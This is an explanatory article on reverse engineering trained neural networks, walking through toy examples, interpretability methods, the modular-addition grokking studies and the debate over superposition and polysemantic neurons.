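# Reverse engineering neural networks: why trained systems are hard to interpret and how much structure they contain

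## What it means to reverse engineer a trained network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. People write the program's code, often no more than a few pages, but they do not choose the weights. An automatic procedure called training adjusts them until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Reverse engineering a trained network means working out how it turns inputs into outputs and explaining that method in terms a person can follow. Researchers call this field mechanistic interpretability.

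Such a field is needed because nobody plans how a trained network will do its job, so there is no design to consult. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that people grow neural networks rather than building them as they do other machines.

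### A network with three neurons

Suppose a network has to detect whether exactly one of two switches is on. Its inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 1 for on and 0 for off. Two neurons, A and B, receive both inputs, and a third neuron receives the outputs of A and B and produces the answer. Each neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, then adds the results and a bias, which is a weight that does not depend on the input. The third neuron outputs this sum. A and B also apply a cutoff called ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero.

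A = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)

B = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)

output = 1·A − 2·B + 0

Those nine weights are the whole network. With both switches on, A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0. With one switch on, A is 1 and B is 0, so the output is 1. The values of A and B are called activations, and they depend on the input, while the weights stay fixed. A and B together form a layer. Larger networks stack many layers, each of which takes the activations of the one before as input.

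Real networks use much the same parts in far greater numbers. A transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, has two main kinds of block. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula W₂·σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂ for one of them. This formula describes the switch network when h is the two switches and σ is the cutoff. The other kind of block, attention, moves information between positions in a text.

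A person can choose nine weights by hand, but researchers don't know how to choose good values for billions, so they start from random ones and train. Suppose the weight on B were −1.5 instead of −2. With both switches on, the output would be 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 where the right answer is 0, a squared error of 0.25. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, so increasing the weight would increase the error. Training therefore lowers the weight slightly, for instance by a tenth of the slope, to −1.6. If the other weights stay fixed, the error drops to 0.16. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights at once in this way and repeats the process over many examples. The adjustments are based only on the error, and none of them involves the idea of counting switches or any other idea about how to solve the problem.

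Training could therefore just as well arrive at different weights. Here is another network for the same task:

C = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

D = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

output = C + D

The network with A and B counts the switches that are on and subtracts two when the count reaches two. The network with C and D compares the switches without counting them.

| Switches | A | B | Counting network | C | D | Comparing network |
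|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on, off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| off, on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| on, on | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both halfway (0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing outputs on the four inputs that define the task cannot distinguish the two, but their outputs differ completely when both switches are set halfway. A network's internal method matters in practice because it determines what the network does on inputs that nobody has tried.

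### Why every number is not yet an explanation

Researchers with full access to a trained network can read all its weights, record every activation, change either, and repeat an experiment exactly, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Yet, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* puts it, "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation".

Complete access to a system's internals may not be enough to understand how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a chip that engineers already understand, the processor of an early Atari games console. They had a complete wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and studied it while it ran three games. The methods found many patterns, but none led to the account that electrical engineering students learn, in which the chip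 fetches an instruction, decodes it, and adds or moves the contents of registers.

In a more recent test, *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, every weight of some small image classifiers as plain text. Each classifier had about 125,000 weights, and the model had no tools and could not run the classifiers. It got local arithmetic right. When Ahmed gave it a network stopped after three training steps, it inferred that there had been about three. It also found the split between vehicles and animals in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes, from the signs of the weights in the last layer. But Ahmed found no sign that it traced the computation from input to output. It mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that sorts animal photographs.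 When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network, the model found the two groups again but misnamed every pair of classes it interpreted, apparently because it relied on the usual order of the labels. These results are mostly from single runs with one model, and a reader with a computer might do much better.

Other results look more promising for reading weights directly. According to *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues at MIT showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of four small game-playing networks, and it named the right game each time without a list to choose from. Ahmed notes that the prompt labelled the input channels (agent, obstacles, rewards and so on), which helps considerably. Naming the game also doesn't explain how the network plays it. Network size seems to matter too. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites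 work by Liu and Yang in which Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457.

### The comparison with a compiled program

Researchers often compare a trained network to a compiled program. A compiler turns source code, which has named variables and comments, into machine instructions that a person can hardly read. Chris Olah, one of the researchers who started the systematic study of network internals, used the comparison in a 2021 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. He said that if someone had found an unknown program on the internet in 2012 that could classify images and translate text, everyone would have rushed to work out what it was doing.

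A trained network is like a compiled program in an important way. Its weights are enough to run it, but they carry no labels. A compiled program is also complete and exact, but it is hard to understand because compilation discards the parts meant for human readers. *Decaf* (2026), a study of software that tries to reverse compilation, lists variable names, types and identifiers among the losses.

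The analogy with reverse engineering software breaks down because a trained network never had source code for its method. A compiled program has a designer who divided the work into functions, each with a purpose, and much of that division survives in the machine code. The code that does exist for a network describes how it learns. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that training then fills it with millions of weights. So a network may have no tidy division into parts, and even its neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated. There is also nothing to check an answer against. Engineers can train a decompiler on pairs of source code and compiled code, but an ordinary trained network has no source code to pair it with.

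Some networks have weights that were designed rather than learned. In 2023 researchers compiled programs from a formal language into transformer weights so that interpretability researchers would have networks whose workings were already known. GPT-6 Astra has since written the 20,486 weights of a network that plays the arcade game Breakout, in one reply and without tools. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives the network's score, as reported by Takehi and colleagues, as 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same shape after 500 million steps of ordinary training. Designed networks are useful for testing interpretability methods, but success on them doesn't establish how well a method works on trained networks.

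### Three things people call understanding

Someone who claims to understand a network may mean that they can predict its outputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as better control. The mechanisms matter because a person can predict the usual outputs without knowing how the network produces them. Someone who has only heard that the switch network reports "exactly one on" can predict all four standard cases, but will be wrong about one of the two networks when the switches are halfway.

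They may also mean that they can name what the parts represent. In the counting network, A represents the number of switches that are on, and B represents whether both are on. Researchers call such a property a feature, whether one neuron represents it or many do so together. For Barez and colleagues, the activation should match the property, and changing the feature should also change the behaviour that goes with it. A list of features is useful, but it doesn't show how the network combines them. Somebody could label A and B correctly without knowing that the output subtracts one from the other.

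The most demanding kind of claim states the algorithm, the steps by which the features combine into an answer. The usual unit of analysis is the circuit, a part of the network and its connections that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation. Olah's standard is that a researcher should understand the algorithm well enough to write the weights by hand. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and its physical implementation. With a neural network, researchers usually know the problem and always know the exact implementation, but they don't know the algorithm.

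### Probing, ablation and patching

Probing tests what information a network's activations contain. A researcher records activations for many inputs and trains a simple classifier to predict some property from them. In the counting network, a probe can tell from B whether both switches are on. In the comparing network, it can't, because C and D are both zero whether the switches are both on or both off. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it.

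Ablation means removing a part and observing what changes. Setting B to zero makes the counting network answer 2 when both switches are on, but its answers in the other three cases stay right. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of their chip one at a time and found that 1,565 removals had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and a few hundred stopped some games but not others. These results don't show that any transistor is specific to one game, such as Donkey Kong, because the transistors implement small general functions such as adding. Ablations are also harder to interpret in language models, because other components sometimes take over the work of the part that a researcher has switched off.

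Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. In the counting network, B is 1 when both switches are on and 0 when only one is on. If we copy the 1 into a run with one switch on, the output falls from 1 to −1, so changing B alone is enough to lower the output by two. Barez and colleagues define the causal importance of a part as this difference, the score on the normal run minus the score on the patched run.

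### How to judge an explanation

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reproduces what the network does, including after someone alters it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish agreement in outputs from agreement in intermediate steps. The explanation "it counts the switches" predicts the comparing network's answers on all four standard inputs, but it is a false account of how the network computes them. Disabling D reveals this, because the network then fails when only the second switch is on, and the counting explanation gives no reason to expect that failure.

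Completeness is how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. One common way to measure it is to replace part of the network with the explanation's version and compare error levels. Suppose the original network has an error of 2, removing the part raises the error to 6, and using the replacement gives 3. The replacement then recovers three quarters of what the part contributed. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain. An explanation that is faithful in most cases can still leave out rare ones that matter for some purposes.

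The full list of weights trivially passes both tests, since it reproduces everything and leaves nothing out. An explanation therefore also has to be short compared with the network. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) defines reverse engineering as faithful summary and excludes a stored simulation of the whole system on these grounds. Length here means description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a stated language. At 32 bits per weight, one of Ahmed's small classifiers takes about four million bits. The sentence that explains the switch network is about as long as the network's nine numbers, so it saves hardly anything.

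A short description can still be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that a zip file is generally no easier to understand than the original. It may also be unrealistic to expect one short description of a whole network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) instead aims for small parts that each have a short description and whose explanations together cover the entire network.

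Lillicrap and Kording doubt that short explanations exist for the most capable networks. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a compact set for playing Go well, and a network that does so has to reflect the complexity of the game. Even if they are right about hard tasks, a network trained on a simple task may not have a simple explanation, because training selects for low error and the shortest method is only one of many that achieve it.

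How far reverse engineering can go therefore depends on three questions. Why are the internals of trained networks hard to read even though we can inspect every number? How much structure does training produce, rather than a collection of special cases that happens to work? Does the length of the shortest program that does the task as well as the network limit how complicated an explanation of the network has to be?

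## A small network taken apart: addition on a clock face

The best-known attempt to explain a whole trained network involves modular addition, in which counting starts again from zero at a fixed number called the modulus. A clock face has a modulus of 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its method from its weights and activations.

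The network receives two numbers, a and b, followed by an equals sign. It scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score. It has one attention block and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), the kind of block that the switch network illustrated. The MLP has 512 neurons, and the whole network has roughly 226,000 weights. The network receives each number only as a label, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4 or that 112 is next to 0.

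### Addition by rotation

Training gave each number a position on a circle. On a circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Consecutive numbers are neighbours when k = 1, while for k = 14 each number is fourteen places further round than the one before. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn leads back to the same point, the sum is automatically reduced modulo 113.

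The network does this in three steps. Its first weights, the embedding, turn a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention block and the MLP then combine these into the cosine and sine of the sum's angle, which needs products:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Finally the network compares this angle with the angle of every candidate answer c:

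cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each candidate c, so the output weights can store them. The result is 1 when c is the right answer and smaller for every other candidate.

A smaller modulus makes it possible to follow the calculation by hand. With modulus 5 and one frequency (k = 1), each step round the circle is 72°. If a = 3 and b = 4, then a is at 216°, where the cosine is −0.81 and the sine is −0.59, and b is at 288°, where the cosine is 0.31 and the sine is −0.95. The cosine of the sum's angle is (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81, and its sine is (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. The scores follow from these two numbers.

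| Candidate c | cos(72°·c) | sin(72°·c) | Score: −0.81·cos + 0.59·sin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| 2 | −0.81 | 0.59 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.81 | −0.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.31 | −0.95 | −0.81 |

Candidate 2 wins, and 3 + 4 = 7 does leave 2 when divided by 5.

### Why one circle is not enough

With modulus 5, the right answer outscores the closest wrong answer by 0.69. With modulus 113, neighboring numbers are about 3.2° apart, so the closest wrong answer scores 0.9985 and the lead shrinks to about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't help, because every circle holds the same 113 evenly spaced points in a different order. The network could still pick the right answer with a tiny lead, but training pushes it to make the lead large.

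The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up their scores. Each circle puts different wrong answers close to the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer is almost opposite the right one and scores −0.990. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, would score about 2.59.

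### How the researchers checked the account

Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding weights. They found only six sizeable frequencies, five of which were used by later parts of the network. They then examined the MLP's activity along the ten directions that the output weights use, one cosine and one sine for each of the five frequencies. In each direction, a single term of the predicted form accounted for 93 to 98% of the variation.

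A close match could still be a by-product of some other method, so they also ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss (its measure of error) much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's activations raised the loss from almost nothing to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.7 from random guessing.

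They also replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. The loss went up by 3% and accuracy didn't change. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same method, though each had its own set of three or four frequencies.

This is strong evidence by the standards of faithfulness and completeness, but the researchers had not explained how the MLP's neurons together compute the products. They knew what went into the MLP and what came out, and they had formulas that fitted most of its neurons.

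### Memorising first, generalising later

Nanda and colleagues trained this network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs. Its test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues first reported this kind of delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that some researchers suspected grokking was a quirk of transformers until others found it in other kinds of network.

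The network seems to learn addition all at once if you look only at the test curve. Nanda and colleagues knew the network's final method, so they could look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did with only its five final frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without those frequencies.

- Up to about pass 1,400, the network memorised the training pairs and made no use of the five frequencies.
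- From 1,400 to 9,400, it came to depend on them more and more, even on pairs it had already memorised. Test performance hardly moved.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the memorised answers faded from the weights and test performance jumped.

So the network had largely formed its circuit for addition before its test results improved. For thousands of training passes, the remaining memorisation outweighed the circuit's effect on the network's answers.

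The change depends on weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights. Without it or a similar restraint, the network never generalised. Barez and colleagues describe an explanation by Varma and colleagues in which a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and weight decay favours whichever needs smaller weights. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every extra example, while the weights needed for the circle method don't grow with the number of examples. The explanation correctly predicted that a network could also return to memorising, which the researchers called ungrokking.

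The effect of training set size fits this account. The network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, but with 20% or less it had not generalised after 40,000 passes. Nanda and colleagues had to increase the weight decay fivefold to get the network to generalise with modulus 53, where there is much less to memorise.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) that a slight change to the network could produce a different method. They called Nanda and colleagues' method the clock and the alternative the pizza. The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two positions instead of multiplying. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the sum by identifying which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, contains the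 midpoint.

The pizza method needs absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its scores have an extra factor:

clock score = cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor lets us distinguish the two methods by their outputs alone. With modulus 5, both 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 give 2. A clock with one frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. A pizza gives it 0.81 for 3 + 4 but only 0.31 for 0 + 2, because 0 and 2 are further apart and their midpoint is closer to the centre. The pizza method fails completely when two numbers are exactly opposite. On a 12-hour face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums differ.

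Zhong and colleagues used modulus 59 and varied how much freedom the attention block had. When they fixed attention to weight both numbers equally, the network learned the pizza method. With one circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. That circle alone gave the right answer for only 32.8% of pairs, while three circles together reached 91.4%. Networks with ordinary attention mostly learned the clock method, and widening the network shifted the point at which one method replaced the other.

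Many networks learned something else. Among the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% arranged their numbers in clean circles, and in deeper networks the share was about a tenth or less. Others placed the numbers along lines or on looping three-dimensional curves. Zhong and colleagues left most of these methods unexplained. Because the methods differ, an explanation of how one network adds may not apply to another.

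### What the neurons do

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied the MLP, the unexplained part of pizza-type networks. The midpoint gives half the sum's angle, so the MLP has to double that angle. They found that nearly every neuron works at one main frequency and has its own offset, φ. The neuron responds to the half-angle shifted by φ, and its output weights are shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

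Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral, the area under a curve. With φ running once round the circle,

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)]·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c)).

The right-hand side is the clock score, apart from a constant. Together the neurons estimate an area, with each contributing one thin rectangle. No single neuron doubles the angle, so examining them one at a time hadn't explained the block.

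When Yip and colleagues tried every input on the main network, this approximation was off by 3 to 5%. They also wanted a guarantee that followed from the weights without trying the inputs, but could only prove that the error was below 48 to 70%, depending on the frequency. They attribute the looseness of this bound to their incomplete understanding of how the rectangles fit together. In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency.

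They also explained why the clock formula fitted these networks' final scores better than the pizza formula, accounting for 98% of the variation against 86%, even though the networks were supposed to use the pizza method. Most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, and this response helps most when the two numbers are nearly opposite, which is where the pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed companion circles with the same compensating effect but thought that they mattered little for the final predictions.

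### One method or several

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas both carry out the same general plan. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle, and the right answer is the number that all the groups share. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number below 91 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. The researchers call the plan an approximate version of that theorem because the groups have no sharp boundaries.

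Their analysis also explains why so few frequencies are enough. If the frequencies are random, the number needed to give the correct answer a comfortable lead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the counts in their trained networks fit this well. Single-frequency solutions exist, but training rarely produces them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the combined activity of all the neurons of one frequency, before the ReLU cutoff. In both networks the inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. A true clock would already have multiplied the two points by this stage, so the inputs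 would form only the rim of the disc.

This challenges the original account of where the multiplication happens. Nanda and colleagues thought attention did part of it, but on the newer view the neurons receive little more than a sum of two waves, and the ReLU supplies the products. The circles, the small set of frequencies and the ablation results all still stand, as does a difference in the final scores, at least as a measurement. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied a test devised by Zhong and colleagues to networks trained with several learning rules at modulus 31. These networks scored between 0.976 and 0.990, compared with 0.85 for Zhong and colleagues' clock network and 0.17 for their pizza network. "Clock" may therefore be a fair description of what these networks output but a poor description of how they compute it.

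Some of the remaining questions now have mathematical answers. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies in a two-layer network to its random starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) shows how to write the weights of such a network directly. Each neuron gets a frequency and two random offsets, one for each input, and its output weights use the sum of the offsets. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. This meets Olah's standard of writing the weights by hand, though for a simpler design than the transformer that Nanda and colleagues reverse engineered.

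### One line of Python

In the programming language Python, the whole task is

`(a + b) % 113`

where % gives the remainder after division. The network's method, stripped to its outline and with equal weights on the five frequencies, looks more like this:

`max(range(113), key=lambda c: sum(cos(2*pi*k*(a+b-c)/113) for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52)))`

Both lines give the same answers, but a reader needs some trigonometry to see that the longer one adds. It also omits most of what the network does, because it computes a + b in the ordinary way before taking any cosines. The network has to work from labels, using an embedding, attention and hundreds of neurons whose outputs only make sense together. Explaining those steps takes pages, and researchers were still revising the explanation years after first publishing it.

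The comparison is a little unfair, since Python's % relies on machinery that the one-line program doesn't show. The explanation is also far shorter than a list of the network's 226,000 weights. But its length depends on the method that training happened to find, and there is a much shorter method for addition. Circles and frequencies don't appear in `(a + b) % 113`, so the researchers had to find them in the network itself.

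## Why single neurons seem to have several meanings

No neuron in the addition network doubles an angle on its own, so examining the neurons one at a time explained little. Researchers had reason to hope that image models would be simpler, because many neurons in those models respond to one thing that a person can name, such as a curve or a dog's head. But other neurons, which researchers call polysemantic, respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

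For several years the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that network layers store more features than they have neurons. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped propose this explanation, wrote that he and much of the field had misread the evidence for it.

### A neuron for cats and cars

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours studying its neurons and set a high standard for saying what a neuron detects. For example, they studied a family of neurons that respond to curved edges, each at its own angle. Images generated to make each neuron fire strongly showed curves, and photographs that excited a neuron contained curves at the expected angle. When they rotated such a photograph, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one in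 the family started. They also tested the neurons on drawn curves, worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, and checked that later neurons used them to detect circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

Neuron 4e:55 fired for cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these had something in common and concluded that they did not. The images they generated to excite the neuron showed a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature".

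Neurons like this make circuits hard to read. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relationships. If 4e:55 had a positive weight to a later neuron that detects trucks, a car front would count as evidence for a truck, but so would a cat's face, unless other weights cancelled its effect.

The same network has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues had expected another pure car detector there. Because the network already had one, they suspected that the mixing was useful. They reasoned that if cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still recover which one is present, and the network needs fewer neurons. They called this superposition.

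### Five features in two numbers

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built a network small enough to show how this could work. It compresses a list of features and then tries to restore it:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x lists the strength of each feature, with 0 for a feature that is absent. The weights W turn this list into a shorter one, h. The same weights transposed, Wᵀ, turn h back into one number per feature. The network then adds a bias b to each number and applies ReLU. Training adjusts W and b so that the output matches x as closely as possible.

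Suppose x has five features and h has only two numbers. If many features are usually present at once, training keeps the two most important and drops the other three. If the features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time, training can keep all five. Each feature then has its own direction in the plane, pointing from the centre of a regular pentagon to one of its corners.

Neighbouring arrows are 72° apart. The overlap between two arrows of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for arrows two corners apart. If feature 1 alone is on, h is simply the first arrow, and multiplying by Wᵀ gives

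(1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31).

ReLU removes the two negative numbers but leaves 0.31 for features 2 and 5, which are absent. These false signals are called interference. A bias of −0.31 on every feature removes them, but it also lowers the correct answer from 1 to 0.69. The network can correct this by making all five arrows about 20% longer and changing the bias to −0.45, so that the output is exactly (1, 0, 0, 0, 0).

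With those weights, the bias removes the error completely as long as one feature is on at full strength. Other inputs cause trouble.

| Features on | Correct output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1, at half strength | (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0.28, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

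In the last row, features 1 and 3 are present, but the network misses both and outputs feature 2, which is absent. Arrows 1 and 3 add up to a shorter arrow that points in exactly the direction of feature 2, so h doesn't show that two features were on.

Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each of the five is on 1% of the time, independently and always at full strength. Two or more are then on together in about one input in a thousand, and the pentagon's average squared error, summed over the five features, is about 0.0013. A network that keeps two features perfectly and ignores the other three has an error of about 0.03, more than twenty times as much. If each feature is on half the time, the pentagon has the larger error, about 1.5, compared with 0.75 for a network that keeps two features perfectly and always outputs 0.5 for the others.

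A researcher who looked only at the two numbers in h would find them polysemantic. If arrow 1 points along the first axis, the first number is 1.2 when feature 1 is on, 0.37 when feature 2 or 5 is on, and negative when feature 3 or 4 is on. The network still has five distinct features, but no feature has its own number.

A real layer has far more dimensions than a plane. In n dimensions, only n arrows can all be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. In 512 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random arrows is typically only about 0.04 in size, where 0 would be a right angle. Elhage and colleagues also showed that, in certain limited cases, a network can compute with features while they are in superposition, for example by taking their absolute values.

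The toy model shows that training can produce superposition when features are sparse and outnumber the dimensions. It is harder to tell whether this happened to neuron 4e:55. The researchers chose the toy model's features and made them independent of one another, but nobody knows in advance what InceptionV1's features are, so "cat face" and "car front" might not be two of them.

### Other ways to get a mixed neuron

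Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is one possible cause of it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two and describes ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition.

The simplest case involves two features, p and q, and two neurons, one with activation p + q and the other with activation p − q. Both neurons respond to both features, so both look mixed. But there are no more features than neurons, and a later layer can recover each feature without interference. Adding the two activations gives 2p, and subtracting the second from the first gives 2q. The features are separate, but each corresponds to a direction that combines both neurons, so examining one neuron at a time doesn't isolate either feature. A network might also represent a feature by something other than a direction, or compute with its inputs without dividing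 them into features at all.

A neuron can also seem to have several meanings because the observer describes it badly. In the addition networks, the activations of many neurons rise and fall in a wave as the sum of the two inputs increases. The pairs of numbers that excite such a neuron would look arbitrary to anyone who didn't know about the wave, but a short formula describes the neuron well.

Surveys of language models suggested that mixed neurons were common. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study in which Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. It also mentions earlier evidence that single neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Counts like these show that people needed several descriptions for one neuron, but not whether the network was saving space, using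 different axes, or following a rule that nobody had recognised.

### The V-shape reading

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. On 15 October 2026 he published an essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", in which he went back to neuron 4e:55. He had seen its grid of cat and car images hundreds of times. This time he asked what single thing the images might have in common, and decided it was a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that this took him about five seconds.

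A cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The proposal needs more support than these two cases, since people can find something in common between almost any two pictures. According to Head Topics, the neuron also responds to pool-table corners and the pointed front of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also lists fox faces and V-shaped flames. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not make it fire. The description "cats and cars" gives no reason to expect these results.

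However, a neuron that detected only V shapes would not explain the whiskers, fur and shiny metal in the images that Olah and colleagues generated in 2020. It is also not obvious why such a neuron would respond to cat legs. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make the more modest claim that the neuron does detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature they have in common.

Tests like those used on curve detectors could help separate the explanations. Plain drawings of a V would show how much of the response comes from the shape alone, and cat faces with the pointed outline removed would show how much comes from the rest. How later layers use the signal matters even more. InceptionV1 has to distinguish cats from cars, so under either explanation it needs other neurons to determine which one is in the image. If superposition is the right explanation, the overlap between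 cats and cars is unwanted and later layers have to remove it, whereas if Cammarata is right, some later neurons should use the V itself, whatever object it belongs to.

Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects. This could be another reason the car signal spread over dog detectors, because a car and a dog facing the same way may have something in common that the network uses.

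*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) split some of InceptionV1's polysemantic neurons into purer features using sparse autoencoders, second networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Such a split doesn't necessarily refute a broader description of a neuron. If a neuron detects pointed shapes, part of its activity could go with cats and another part with cars, much as the category "vehicle" includes both lorries and bicycles. But a researcher who wants to know why the network classified a picture as a cat needs the finer description.

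### How a neuron might acquire its meanings

Cammarata proposes recursive generalisation as an alternative to superposition. In his account, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then comes to detect others, each related to something it already detects. His example is a neuron in a language model that detected the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy" and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would think them unrelated, but each step makes sense given the one before.

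The two explanations differ on which things should share a neuron. Superposition works best when a neuron combines features that rarely occur together, because interference does harm only when they coincide. Recursive generalisation combines things that are similar in some respect. Cats and cars fit both explanations, since they seldom appear in the same photograph and can both have pointed shapes. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to examine many neurons, using a measure of similarity chosen before they see which things each neuron combines.

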